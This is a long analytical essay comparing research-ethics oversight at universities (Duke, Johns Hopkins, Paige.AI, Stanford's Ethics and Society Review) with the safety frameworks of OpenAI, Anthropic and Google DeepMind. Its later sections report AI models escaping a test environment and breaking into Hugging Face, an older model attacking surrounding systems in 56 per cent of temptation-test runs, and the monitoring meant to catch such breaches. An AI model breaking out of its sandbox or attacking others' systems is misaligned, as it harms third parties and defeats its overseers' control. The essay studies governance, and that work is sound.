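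Duke submitted correction plans in February and April, and the office rejected both. On May 10 it suspended Duke's power to enrol people in federally funded research, and Duke extended the halt to new studies with other funding. About 2,000 experiments stopped, except those that gave patients essential treatment. A 12-member task force wrote a new plan within days, and the office lifted the suspension on May 14. Duke agreed to create a second board, add more community members, re-review some recent approvals and send the government quarterly reports.

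A similar case followed two years later at Johns Hopkins, where Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, died after inhaling hexamethonium in a study of how healthy lungs respond to irritation. The successor agency, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. In its letter, OHRP (2001) found that the board had approved the study without obtaining published evidence, available through routine searches, that the drug could damage the lungs. The boards did not discuss most new studies at meetings, and minutes did not yet exist for 18 of the medical school's last 21 meetings. Some members had taken part in reviews despite conflicts of interest.

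The letter described the members as sincerely committed to protecting participants. The inspectors were also concerned that the medical school had too few boards and staff for its workload. Minnesota's board was similarly overloaded.

The suspension of human research at Johns Hopkins affected about 2,400 studies and at least 15,000 people, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. News On 6's *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* reported that the university called it "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous". Bren (2001), in the FDA's magazine, wrote that the government reinstated most of the studies after three days. The university promised more boards, better training and clearer consent forms.

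Ordinary warnings had failed at both universities. Duke had spent months producing plans that the government rejected, and OHRP had already told Hopkins in October 2000 that its continuing review had to be substantive. Each university produced an acceptable plan within a week of having its research suspended. The threat of losing a whole research programme evidently got the attention of senior officials when a letter to the IRB had not. In the approval model, this threat increases what the institution loses when its review is bad.

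The speed is a reason for caution, though, because the government restored research based on a plan, before anybody could know whether review had improved. Duke's later record is mixed. In early 2018 the National Institutes of Health suspended seven of its grants over misconduct allegations and concerns about patient safety, according to the Duke Chronicle's *NIH suspended 7 Duke research grants in 2018 over misconduct allegations* (2019). Michael Carome, who had handled the 1999 suspension for the government, told Medscape Medical News' *Grants to Duke Suspended Amid Concern for Patient Safety* that the new case was reminiscent of the old one. The later trouble came nineteen years after the first suspension and may have had different causes, but a second board evidently did not prevent it.

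Suspending all of a university's research also hurts people in properly run studies. During the shutdown at Duke, a cardiologist had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental treatment. A regulator who knows this will be reluctant to suspend a whole programme, and universities know that. In PBS NewsHour's *Research Halt*, Ernest Prentice explained that the government had closed the whole Hopkins programme instead of the one study because an allegation about a single trial leads investigators to evaluate the entire system.

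The Duke and Hopkins suspensions are only indirect evidence about institutional conflicts, because neither case was about the university's ownership of what it was testing. None of the 31 findings in the Hopkins letter concerned the university's finances. The direct evidence is from Pennsylvania, where the FDA closed all the clinical trials at Wilson's institute in January 2000. The closure stopped research in which the university had a stake, but only after Gelsinger had died.

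The regulator also needs independence from the people it regulates. In 1999 the federal office that suspended Duke was part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research the office oversaw. That June, a panel appointed by the NIH director recommended moving the office up to the level of the health secretary, according to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). The government created OHRP outside the NIH in 2000.

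In the invented trial, a federal inspector might fault the board for a missing quorum or ignoring the animal data, but no federal rule would require the inspector to ask about the 5 per cent.

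## University AI research that leads to companies

Most safeguards in medicine take effect when a university wants to test something on people. Much AI research involves no such test, so a university can develop a model, license it to a start-up for shares and profit from its sale without an ethics board looking at the work.

### Why review boards miss most AI research

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that institutional review boards (IRBs) such as Stanford's do not count a study of an algorithm as research on human subjects, so most AI research there goes ahead without IRB review. The boundary is hard to draw because training data often come from people. A federal advisory committee, SACHRP (2022), considered when those people count as human subjects, but its members could not agree on a concise background description of AI.

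Even when a board reviews an AI study, section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule directs it to disregard the long-range effects of applying the findings. PRIMR's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, a post from an association for research ethics professionals, gives the example of a 2017 study whose researchers claimed that an algorithm trained on social media photographs of openly gay people could recognise sexual orientation from faces. Critics feared that repressive governments would use such a tool. A board could have considered the risks to the people in the photographs, but not the danger to others.

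The rule is lopsided because a board may count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour, but may not count the long-range harms of applying it. In the approval model, V would include an algorithm's long-range benefits while H left out its long-range harms. There is still a reasonable case for the limit, because almost any research could eventually hurt someone, and a board free to speculate about distant effects could block whatever its members disliked. Microsoft has run a research ethics programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies, but Bernstein and colleagues describe such a broad remit as rare.

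### The Paige.AI licence

The review board at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York reportedly approved the center's best-known AI venture. The dispute that followed was mostly about matters outside the board's remit.

Paige.AI launched in February 2018 with $25 million in venture capital and a plan to help doctors diagnose cancer from images of tissue. Its main advantage was an exclusive licence to images from the hospital's archive of 25 million patient slides. The licence ran for eight years, according to the New York State Science and Technology Law Center, and the hospital received about 9 per cent of the company.

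ProPublica, reporting with The New York Times that September, found that several insiders also held shares. The three founders were David Klimstra, who chaired the pathology department, Thomas Fuchs, who ran a computational pathology laboratory, and Norman Selby, who sat on the hospital board's executive committee. Three other board members had invested. The hospital's chief medical officer, José Baselga, chaired the company's scientific advisory board until he resigned from the hospital over undisclosed industry payments.

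Klimstra told colleagues that an IRB had approved the project. He said the hospital would remove personal health information from the records of patients who had not consented to sharing, typically 30 to 40 per cent of patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that it shared only digital images and diagnostic data without identifiers, and that the slides never left its possession. These steps address patients' privacy, which an IRB is responsible for reviewing. An IRB has no duty to ask whether 9 per cent was a fair price or why the hospital's leaders were among the buyers. ProPublica did not report whether the IRB knew about the hospital's shares.

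The review of the business side was weak. The hospital did not commission an independent valuation of the archive or invite competing bids. Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, said the board had relied on some of the investors to set a value, with guidance from hedge fund leaders among its members, and that a law firm had called it a good deal. Federal law does not specifically require bids or appraisals, but a charity dealing with its own insiders must show that they got no special treatment.

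Beattie defended the deal by saying that the hospital had looked for outside investors and failed to find any. "We were desperate," he said. Klimstra, however, told staff that Google had twice asked about access to the slides and the hospital had turned it down, while Beattie said there had never been serious talks. The hospital also said that independent members of its board and management had vetted the deal, and that everyone with an interest had to stay out of its decisions about the company. Recusal determines who votes, but it doesn't help the remaining members judge what the archive is worth.

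Staff pathologists objected that the founders had received shares in a company built on 60 years of their department's work, and some had learned of the deal online. They also questioned the use of patients' data for profit without the patients' knowledge. After the reporters began asking questions, Klimstra said he would give up his stake.

### What the hospital changed

The hospital hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton to review its handling of conflicts more widely. The firm's lawyers interviewed 36 people and examined 25,000 documents, and one of them, Mark Goodman, presented the findings to staff in April 2019. According to ProPublica, he said that since 2014 senior executives had not been required to bring their financial ties before the conflicts advisory committee, because the committee reported to them. Goodman thought that reasoning made sense, but the general counsel's office,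 which was supposed to oversee executives instead, never set up formal procedures, so conflicts persisted without firewalls.

The hospital had responded to this difficulty, which the Institute of Medicine described in 2009, by removing the check instead of giving it to a more independent body. Its policy already called for a board committee to oversee conflicts, but nobody had put that into practice. Goodman said the review had found no intentional wrongdoing, harm to patients or compromised research. He did not discuss particular deals, so his findings do not show whether the Paige.AI licence was improper.

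By then the hospital had changed several rules. In January 2019, ProPublica reported, it made permanent a ban on board members investing in start-ups it had helped found. It also barred top executives from the boards of drug and health care companies, and stopped employees who represented it on company boards from keeping shares or options as pay. In April it promised to set up the missing board committee, audit its own compliance and publish its researchers' financial interests.

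Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Information Sharing & Review Process for COI and Related Matters* (2020) addresses the late notice that McCoy's interviewees complained about. The technology transfer office must alert the compliance office once the two sides have settled the main terms of a licence, but before anyone signs. It must say whether the deal includes an exclusive licence to clinical data, images or patient samples. It must also flag a non-exclusive licence to more than about 1,000 records if the product will contain them or use algorithms based on them. Compliance staff then check the company's list of shareholders for hospital insiders. If the hospital has a stake and research on the product continues there, everyone on the research team is told about the stake.

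Under this procedure, somebody outside the licensing office would have seen who Paige.AI's shareholders were before the deal closed. The hospital's strictest test, which requires researchers to demonstrate compelling circumstances, would still not have applied, because it covers only studies that intervene on people, such as drug trials. Training software on stored images involves no intervention, so it would need only the conflict committee's ordinary approval. The procedure sets out what the hospital requires, but it doesn't show how many licences staff have refused or renegotiated since.

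Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston had supported trustees who invested in its start-ups, but it reversed its policy after enquiries from The Boston Globe, according to *Dana-Farber reverses trustee investment policy* in Becker's Hospital Review. Its trustees may no longer invest in companies created mainly to license its technology, or serve as their executives or directors.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

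Stanford has tried to fill the gap left by the IRB. In 2020 a group of its scholars set up the Ethics and Society Review, or ESR, with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. No regulation compels researchers to take part. The review works because HAI withholds grant money until it is complete:

1. Applicants add a statement of about a page to their proposal. They describe risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and commit to design choices that would reduce them.
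2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each one. One knows the broad field and the other brings a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then decides which to recommend straight away and which need a reply from the researchers.
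5. The researchers respond in writing or in conversation, and may promise further changes.
6. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's leaders decide.

One of the first projects was a sensor to detect stress at work. The researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse it but offered no specific protection, so the panel asked for more. Their reply covered data security but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the design's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although a company that licensed the sensor would not have to keep those features.

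In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for replies from all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal, though at least one panellist had been interested in vetoing several. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the reviewers raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned, which is better evidence of useful work than the approval rate.

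Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the small projects, and 23 of the 35 projects (66 per cent) responded. Of these, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. Because the sample was so small, the 58 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. In interviews, 4 of 16 researchers named a concrete change they had made, and for 2 of them the change was significant. Six more expected the review to shape their projects later.

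These figures come from the people who designed the review, although researchers from outside the panel and the funding programme did the interviews. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of what applicants thought beforehand, and a few had applied because of the ethics requirement. The survey is fair evidence that researchers can tolerate such a review, but weaker evidence that the research became safer, since nobody followed the projects to see what harm the changes prevented.

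By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a concern in 80 per cent of projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. HAI's letter includes no count of refusals. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, still required the statement and listed the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria.

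### How strong the lever is

Withholding a grant only influences researchers who need it. Bernstein and colleagues defend the review against the charge that it limits academic freedom by noting that researchers can look for money elsewhere, but this also means they can avoid the review. HAI's small grants are worth up to $75,000 each, and its large grants provide up to $500,000 at first and up to $2 million more later. A founder whose company had raised $25 million from investors, as Paige.AI had, could do without either.

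The panel's power to refuse is also limited, because it only makes recommendations and HAI decides. Researchers in the survey mostly favoured letting it reject proposals, but one medical researcher reasonably objected that an IRB gets into serious trouble if it passes harmful studies, while the ESR would face no such consequences, so it was unclear how much authority the panel should have.

### Whether anyone reviews Stanford's own stake

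The ESR does not examine what the university might earn. The *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, its instructions for applicants, requires researchers to consider what happens when their work "becomes commercialized outside of your direct control", but this question is about harm to the public. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the first year's concerns into 14 themes, none of which was the university's financial interest. The closest were concerns about a particular collaborator and a miscellaneous group that included intellectual property.

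Yet the university may come to own what the panel reviews. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, the call for large grants, requires winners to accept the university's terms on inventions, patents and licensing. Neither call sets a separate conflict-of-interest rule for HAI's or Stanford's own stake. One defence is that the proposal stage is too early for such a rule, because there is no invention to license yet, and that another office can deal with any later income.

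That office works under Stanford University's *Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research Involving Human Subjects* (2005), which the university last revised on July 14, 2026. The policy suits AI institutes well in some ways. It covers royalties, milestone payments and shares from licences, and stakes acquired by "accelerator" programmes that help inventions reach the market. It also treats an institute's director as an institutional leader. If a private company sponsors the institute's research on people, any shares the director holds in that company count as significant, whatever their value.

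The revision extended the policy to some exchanges of sensitive health data, so it would probably now cover a deal like Paige.AI's. Stanford's contracts offices also review agreements to transfer such data, including for secondary uses, according to Stanford University (2026). But the revision replaced fixed limits on investments and royalties with case-by-case management, leaving more to the judgement of the people in charge.

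| | Stanford, 2026 | Memorial Sloan Kettering, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered when the institution has a stake | Studies of people, and some uses and exchanges of health data | Any research at the hospital that develops or evaluates the licensed invention |
| Default ban on testing its own product | None in the policy | Only for studies that intervene on people, unless circumstances are compelling |
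| Who decides | The vice provost and dean of research, on a committee's advice | The conflict-of-interest committee or someone it designates |

Neither set of rules makes the decision independent of the institution. Stanford's provost appoints the committee, which may include outsiders but does not have to. Washington University's medical policy is somewhat stronger because it expects an unaffiliated member to be present. The hospital's rules cover the most AI work because they apply to laboratory research as well as trials.

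Suppose a Stanford laboratory uses an HAI grant to build software that ranks job applicants, trains it on made-up CVs, and licenses it to a start-up in exchange for shares. The IRB would have no human subjects to protect. The ESR panel would probably ask whether the software discriminates, but the instructions would not prompt it to ask about the shares. The institutional conflict policy would not apply because the project involves no research on people and no health data. Stanford has a separate policy for the professor's own shares, so the university's shares are the most likely to escape review.

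## Safety review units inside AI companies

A university's stake in a start-up can go unnoticed, but the conflict of interest is obvious at a company that sells AI models, because it employs the reviewers and depends on selling what they review. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have each published a framework for testing models for dangerous abilities and dealing with those they find. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

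Lawmakers have begun to give these documents some legal weight. OpenAI uses its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers, among other dangers, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. But OpenAI still assesses the risks itself and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither the law nor the code requires a developer to get outside approval before it trains or releases a model.

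### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version came out in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development as well.

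Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, which may involve outside experts. If it has, staff write a second report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. It tries to keep these changes "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

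The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". An IRB is in nearly the opposite position, because university officials can't override its refusal.

OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes any final decisions on the group's behalf. A member who wants another term therefore needs the goodwill of the people whose plans the group reviews. Short terms do bring in fresh views, and a chief executive who openly takes responsibility for a decision can't blame a committee for it. These are reasonable arguments for the design, but it leaves the group with only an advisory role.

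OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announces it publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Employees can report suspected violations under a separate policy on raising concerns. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. The second right may be more useful, because it lets staff notice when leadership has gone against the group's advice.

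### How Anthropic approves a model

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company's specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can proceed.

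Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a formal part in the decision, which OpenAI's advisory group does not. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a founder, he is harder to ignore than a junior reviewer but has more to gain from the company's success.

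The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company, usually receive the report after the decision. But they must approve it when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role. This argument holds that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already create. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the approval requirement as a special case of extra oversight. A second check is sensible here because competitive pressure makes the argument tempting. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and the two people who approve the report are the most likely to do so.

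Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to bring its own models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. A hospital could defend a doubtful trial the same way, by saying a worse hospital would otherwise run it. The argument is stronger for AI, because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, whoever built it, but a company would find it convenient whether or not it was true.

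Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors have strong protections that it doesn't yet match. It has made no commitment to delay if it is level with a careless rival, although it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

Anthropic's rules on dissent are more detailed than OpenAI's. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. The company promises to protect people from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them raising safety concerns. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists an emergency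 alert system and a general forum for suggestions.

Anthropic must give its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had to give the full report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The 200 employees are still a much larger audience than an IRB's minutes usually reach. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but, like university accreditation, this check doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were right.

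### Google DeepMind and the four tests

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The model can go on general release only after a corporate governance body judges the case adequate, which gives that body a power closer to an IRB's than OpenAI's advisory group has. However, these bodies are part of Google, and the framework gives little detail on who sits on them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the three companies' policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic has since written the most about how that would work.

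| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see the facts: who assesses the model? | Staff test it, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews their reports | Staff write a Risk Report, which at least 200 employees see in full | Staff test it and write a safety case |
| They can refuse: who decides? | The chief executive or a designated person, on the group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
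| They refuse when they should: who appoints and pays the reviewers? | Company leaders appoint the group and its chair | The company employs the officer | Google |
| The refusal holds: who can overrule? | The chief executive can overrule the group, and the board can reverse the chief executive | The board and the Trust must approve if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | Not specified |
| The refusal holds: where does dissent go? | A policy on raising concerns | The officer, another executive or, in some cases, a board member | Not specified |

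Equity pay is another weakness under the third test. When OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness in December 2025, CIOL's *OpenAI seeks Head of Preparedness as AI risks move center stage* reported a salary of up to $555,000 plus equity. An IRB member who holds shares in a trial's sponsor cannot vote on that trial. If AI companies applied the same rule, they would lose many of the people they now rely on to review models. A company could pay its reviewers only in cash, which would remove their personal stake but not the company's.

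### The overseers above management

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have put a body with a public purpose above their executives. At OpenAI, this body is the Safety and Security Committee. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.

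The Foundation, the committee's parent, held about 26 per cent of the company after that restructuring, so it becomes richer when the company does. It spends its money on charitable work, so the Institute of Medicine's worry about money that serves good ends also applies. A director might reason that releasing a model will pay for medical research. The stake is also far larger, relative to the Foundation's other income, than licence income is for most universities.

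Anthropic's trustees do not profit from the company they oversee. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post, quotes the company's first description of the Trust, which planned for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic to elect a majority of its board within four years. Existing trustees choose new ones. In April 2026 the scaling policy gave the trustees the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

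The Trust is therefore more financially independent of the company than OpenAI's committee is, but it has less direct influence over releases. It can't veto an ordinary release, and its main power, choosing directors, works slowly. According to Anthropic's 2023 account of the Trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change its powers without the trustees' consent.

Plans to go public could strain both arrangements. A listed company's share price can fall on the day it announces a delay, and its staff, including those who review its models, can sell their shares. But securities law punishes false statements to investors, so going public also makes it riskier for a company to exaggerate the quality of its safety reviews.

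A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell part of its stake. Because its control rests on a right to appoint the company's directors, it could in principle reduce its financial interest without giving up oversight, much as a university can sell its shares before a trial. For Anthropic's Trust, the main question is who could assemble the supermajority. Scattered public investors would find that hard, but a few large funds might not. Google's models already belong to a listed company, Alphabet, whose huge advertising business lets it delay one model more easily than a company that sells little else.

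### Two earlier bodies that broke up

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools. Within days Axon paused the project, and nine of the 12 members resigned.

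Smith went ahead despite the board's refusal, and the public row that followed probably did more to stop the project than the vote had. The members could risk a public row because they had other jobs and reputations of their own, whereas a salaried reviewer who resigns gives up an income and, often, unvested shares.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a research group rather than a review unit, but it showed how much a safety team depends on its resources. OpenAI formed it in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other teams. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing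 power. OpenAI said that spreading the work through the company would help it meet its safety goals. A lack of resources can weaken a safety team without anyone overruling it, as having too few members weakened a board at Minnesota.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, set up a Preparedness team alongside the advisory group, according to the summary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The team worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

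*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), a report for The Next Web, relayed a newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

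OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Both describe named people in charge of separate risks, which match the three categories in the *Preparedness Framework*. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. This matters because some dangers cross categories. A model that is good at both hacking and improving its own training might worry someone who saw both sets of results, even if each lead found their own results tolerable. Constantin was concerned that no single team still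 had the whole picture. In OpenAI's favour, the head of safety and the advisory group both still look across categories, at least on paper.

Some older documents suggest a real change in how the work was organised. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI wanted one person to lead the technical strategy and execution of the whole framework. The May 2026 governance framework listed a Head of Preparedness among those who could propose amendments. The August statement named a head of safety but did not mention a Head of Preparedness.

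Even if the Financial Times was entirely right, OpenAI may not have broken any of its own rules. The section on responsibilities in its 2025 framework assigns duties to the advisory group, the head of the safety organisation and the company's leaders, but none to a Preparedness team. Universities do not have this freedom with their ethics review.

### The three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

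*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is an open letter from the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council. In it, they deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site, and say the story undermined their own work. They also deny telling the media about their dismissal. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at the company had raised it with them.

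Each also answered a more specific concern:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The letter maintains that the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation while the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable by human monitors. By the letter's account, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.
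- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She had asked for the access to end, but the IT department did not remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

No independent body has published findings on any of this. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a real confidentiality rule and still enforce it most severely against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to control what information leaves the company, since details of a dangerous model could help an attacker or a competitor. The Hutchinson centre's decision not to renew John Pesando's contract was just as hard to interpret.

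The dismissals matter for review even if the company was right on every point. Reviewers who work with outside evaluators have to share information with them, and if they can't tell which exchanges are acceptable, the safe course is to share less. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would make sense even to someone who thought the firings fair. They also describe their former colleagues as afraid to speak, but they have an obvious interest in that claim and nobody has tested it. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which is some evidence that OpenAI's staff had been willing to disagree in public.

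The three sent their letter to the committee that can review management's decisions, but only after management had dismissed them. A rule requiring the committee to approve the dismissal of senior safety staff, or at least to hear from them first, would have involved it before the decision was final. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework has such a rule.

### What delayed Astra

The best-documented case of a safety process costing an AI company time and money also comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find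 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, though some accounts describe a halt to the whole project. A separate decision, to hold its largest planned reinforcement learning run, set the company back more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the run was still on hold and that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff are expected to stop the work if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

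| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned run on hold and said it would revise its framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
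| September 3 | Released Astra |

The episode is evidence that a company will sometimes give up valuable work for safety. On August 7 OpenAI acted on a danger it couldn't rule out, which is the cautious reading of its own rule. It also told the public before it had to. Dukakis Institute commentary credited it with disclosing "unusually well, including facts against its own interest".

It is much harder to establish whether the reviewers caused the delay. OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. Management may have followed the group's advice, gone further than the group advised, or acted before asking. The company also had strong reasons of its own to stop, because its agents had just broken into another firm's systems. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. In the approval model,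 a traced harm like this raises the institution's expected loss, so even a reviewer who cared only about the company would have become stricter. The Duke and Johns Hopkins suspensions also followed failures, but an outside regulator imposed them.

OpenAI released its first Critical model only 27 days after announcing that it might have one. Speed alone doesn't show that the review was weak, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported some substantial improvements. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

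Another test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, giving the models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, the older model tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work, so the restriction had drawbacks for the public as well as for the company.

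The Dukakis Institute objected that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and did the assessment itself. The refusal and temptation tests have the same weakness. They may be accurate, but the company chose what to test and decided when the results were good enough.

The episode also exposed gaps in what the reviewers could see and in the rules they applied. Before the break-in, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools, so no reviewer could have known everything the models were doing. The 2025 framework said that the company expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way on August 18, eleven days after OpenAI found that Astra might already have reached that level.

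Later documents called for checks earlier in a model's development. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

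### Where the university comparison holds and fails

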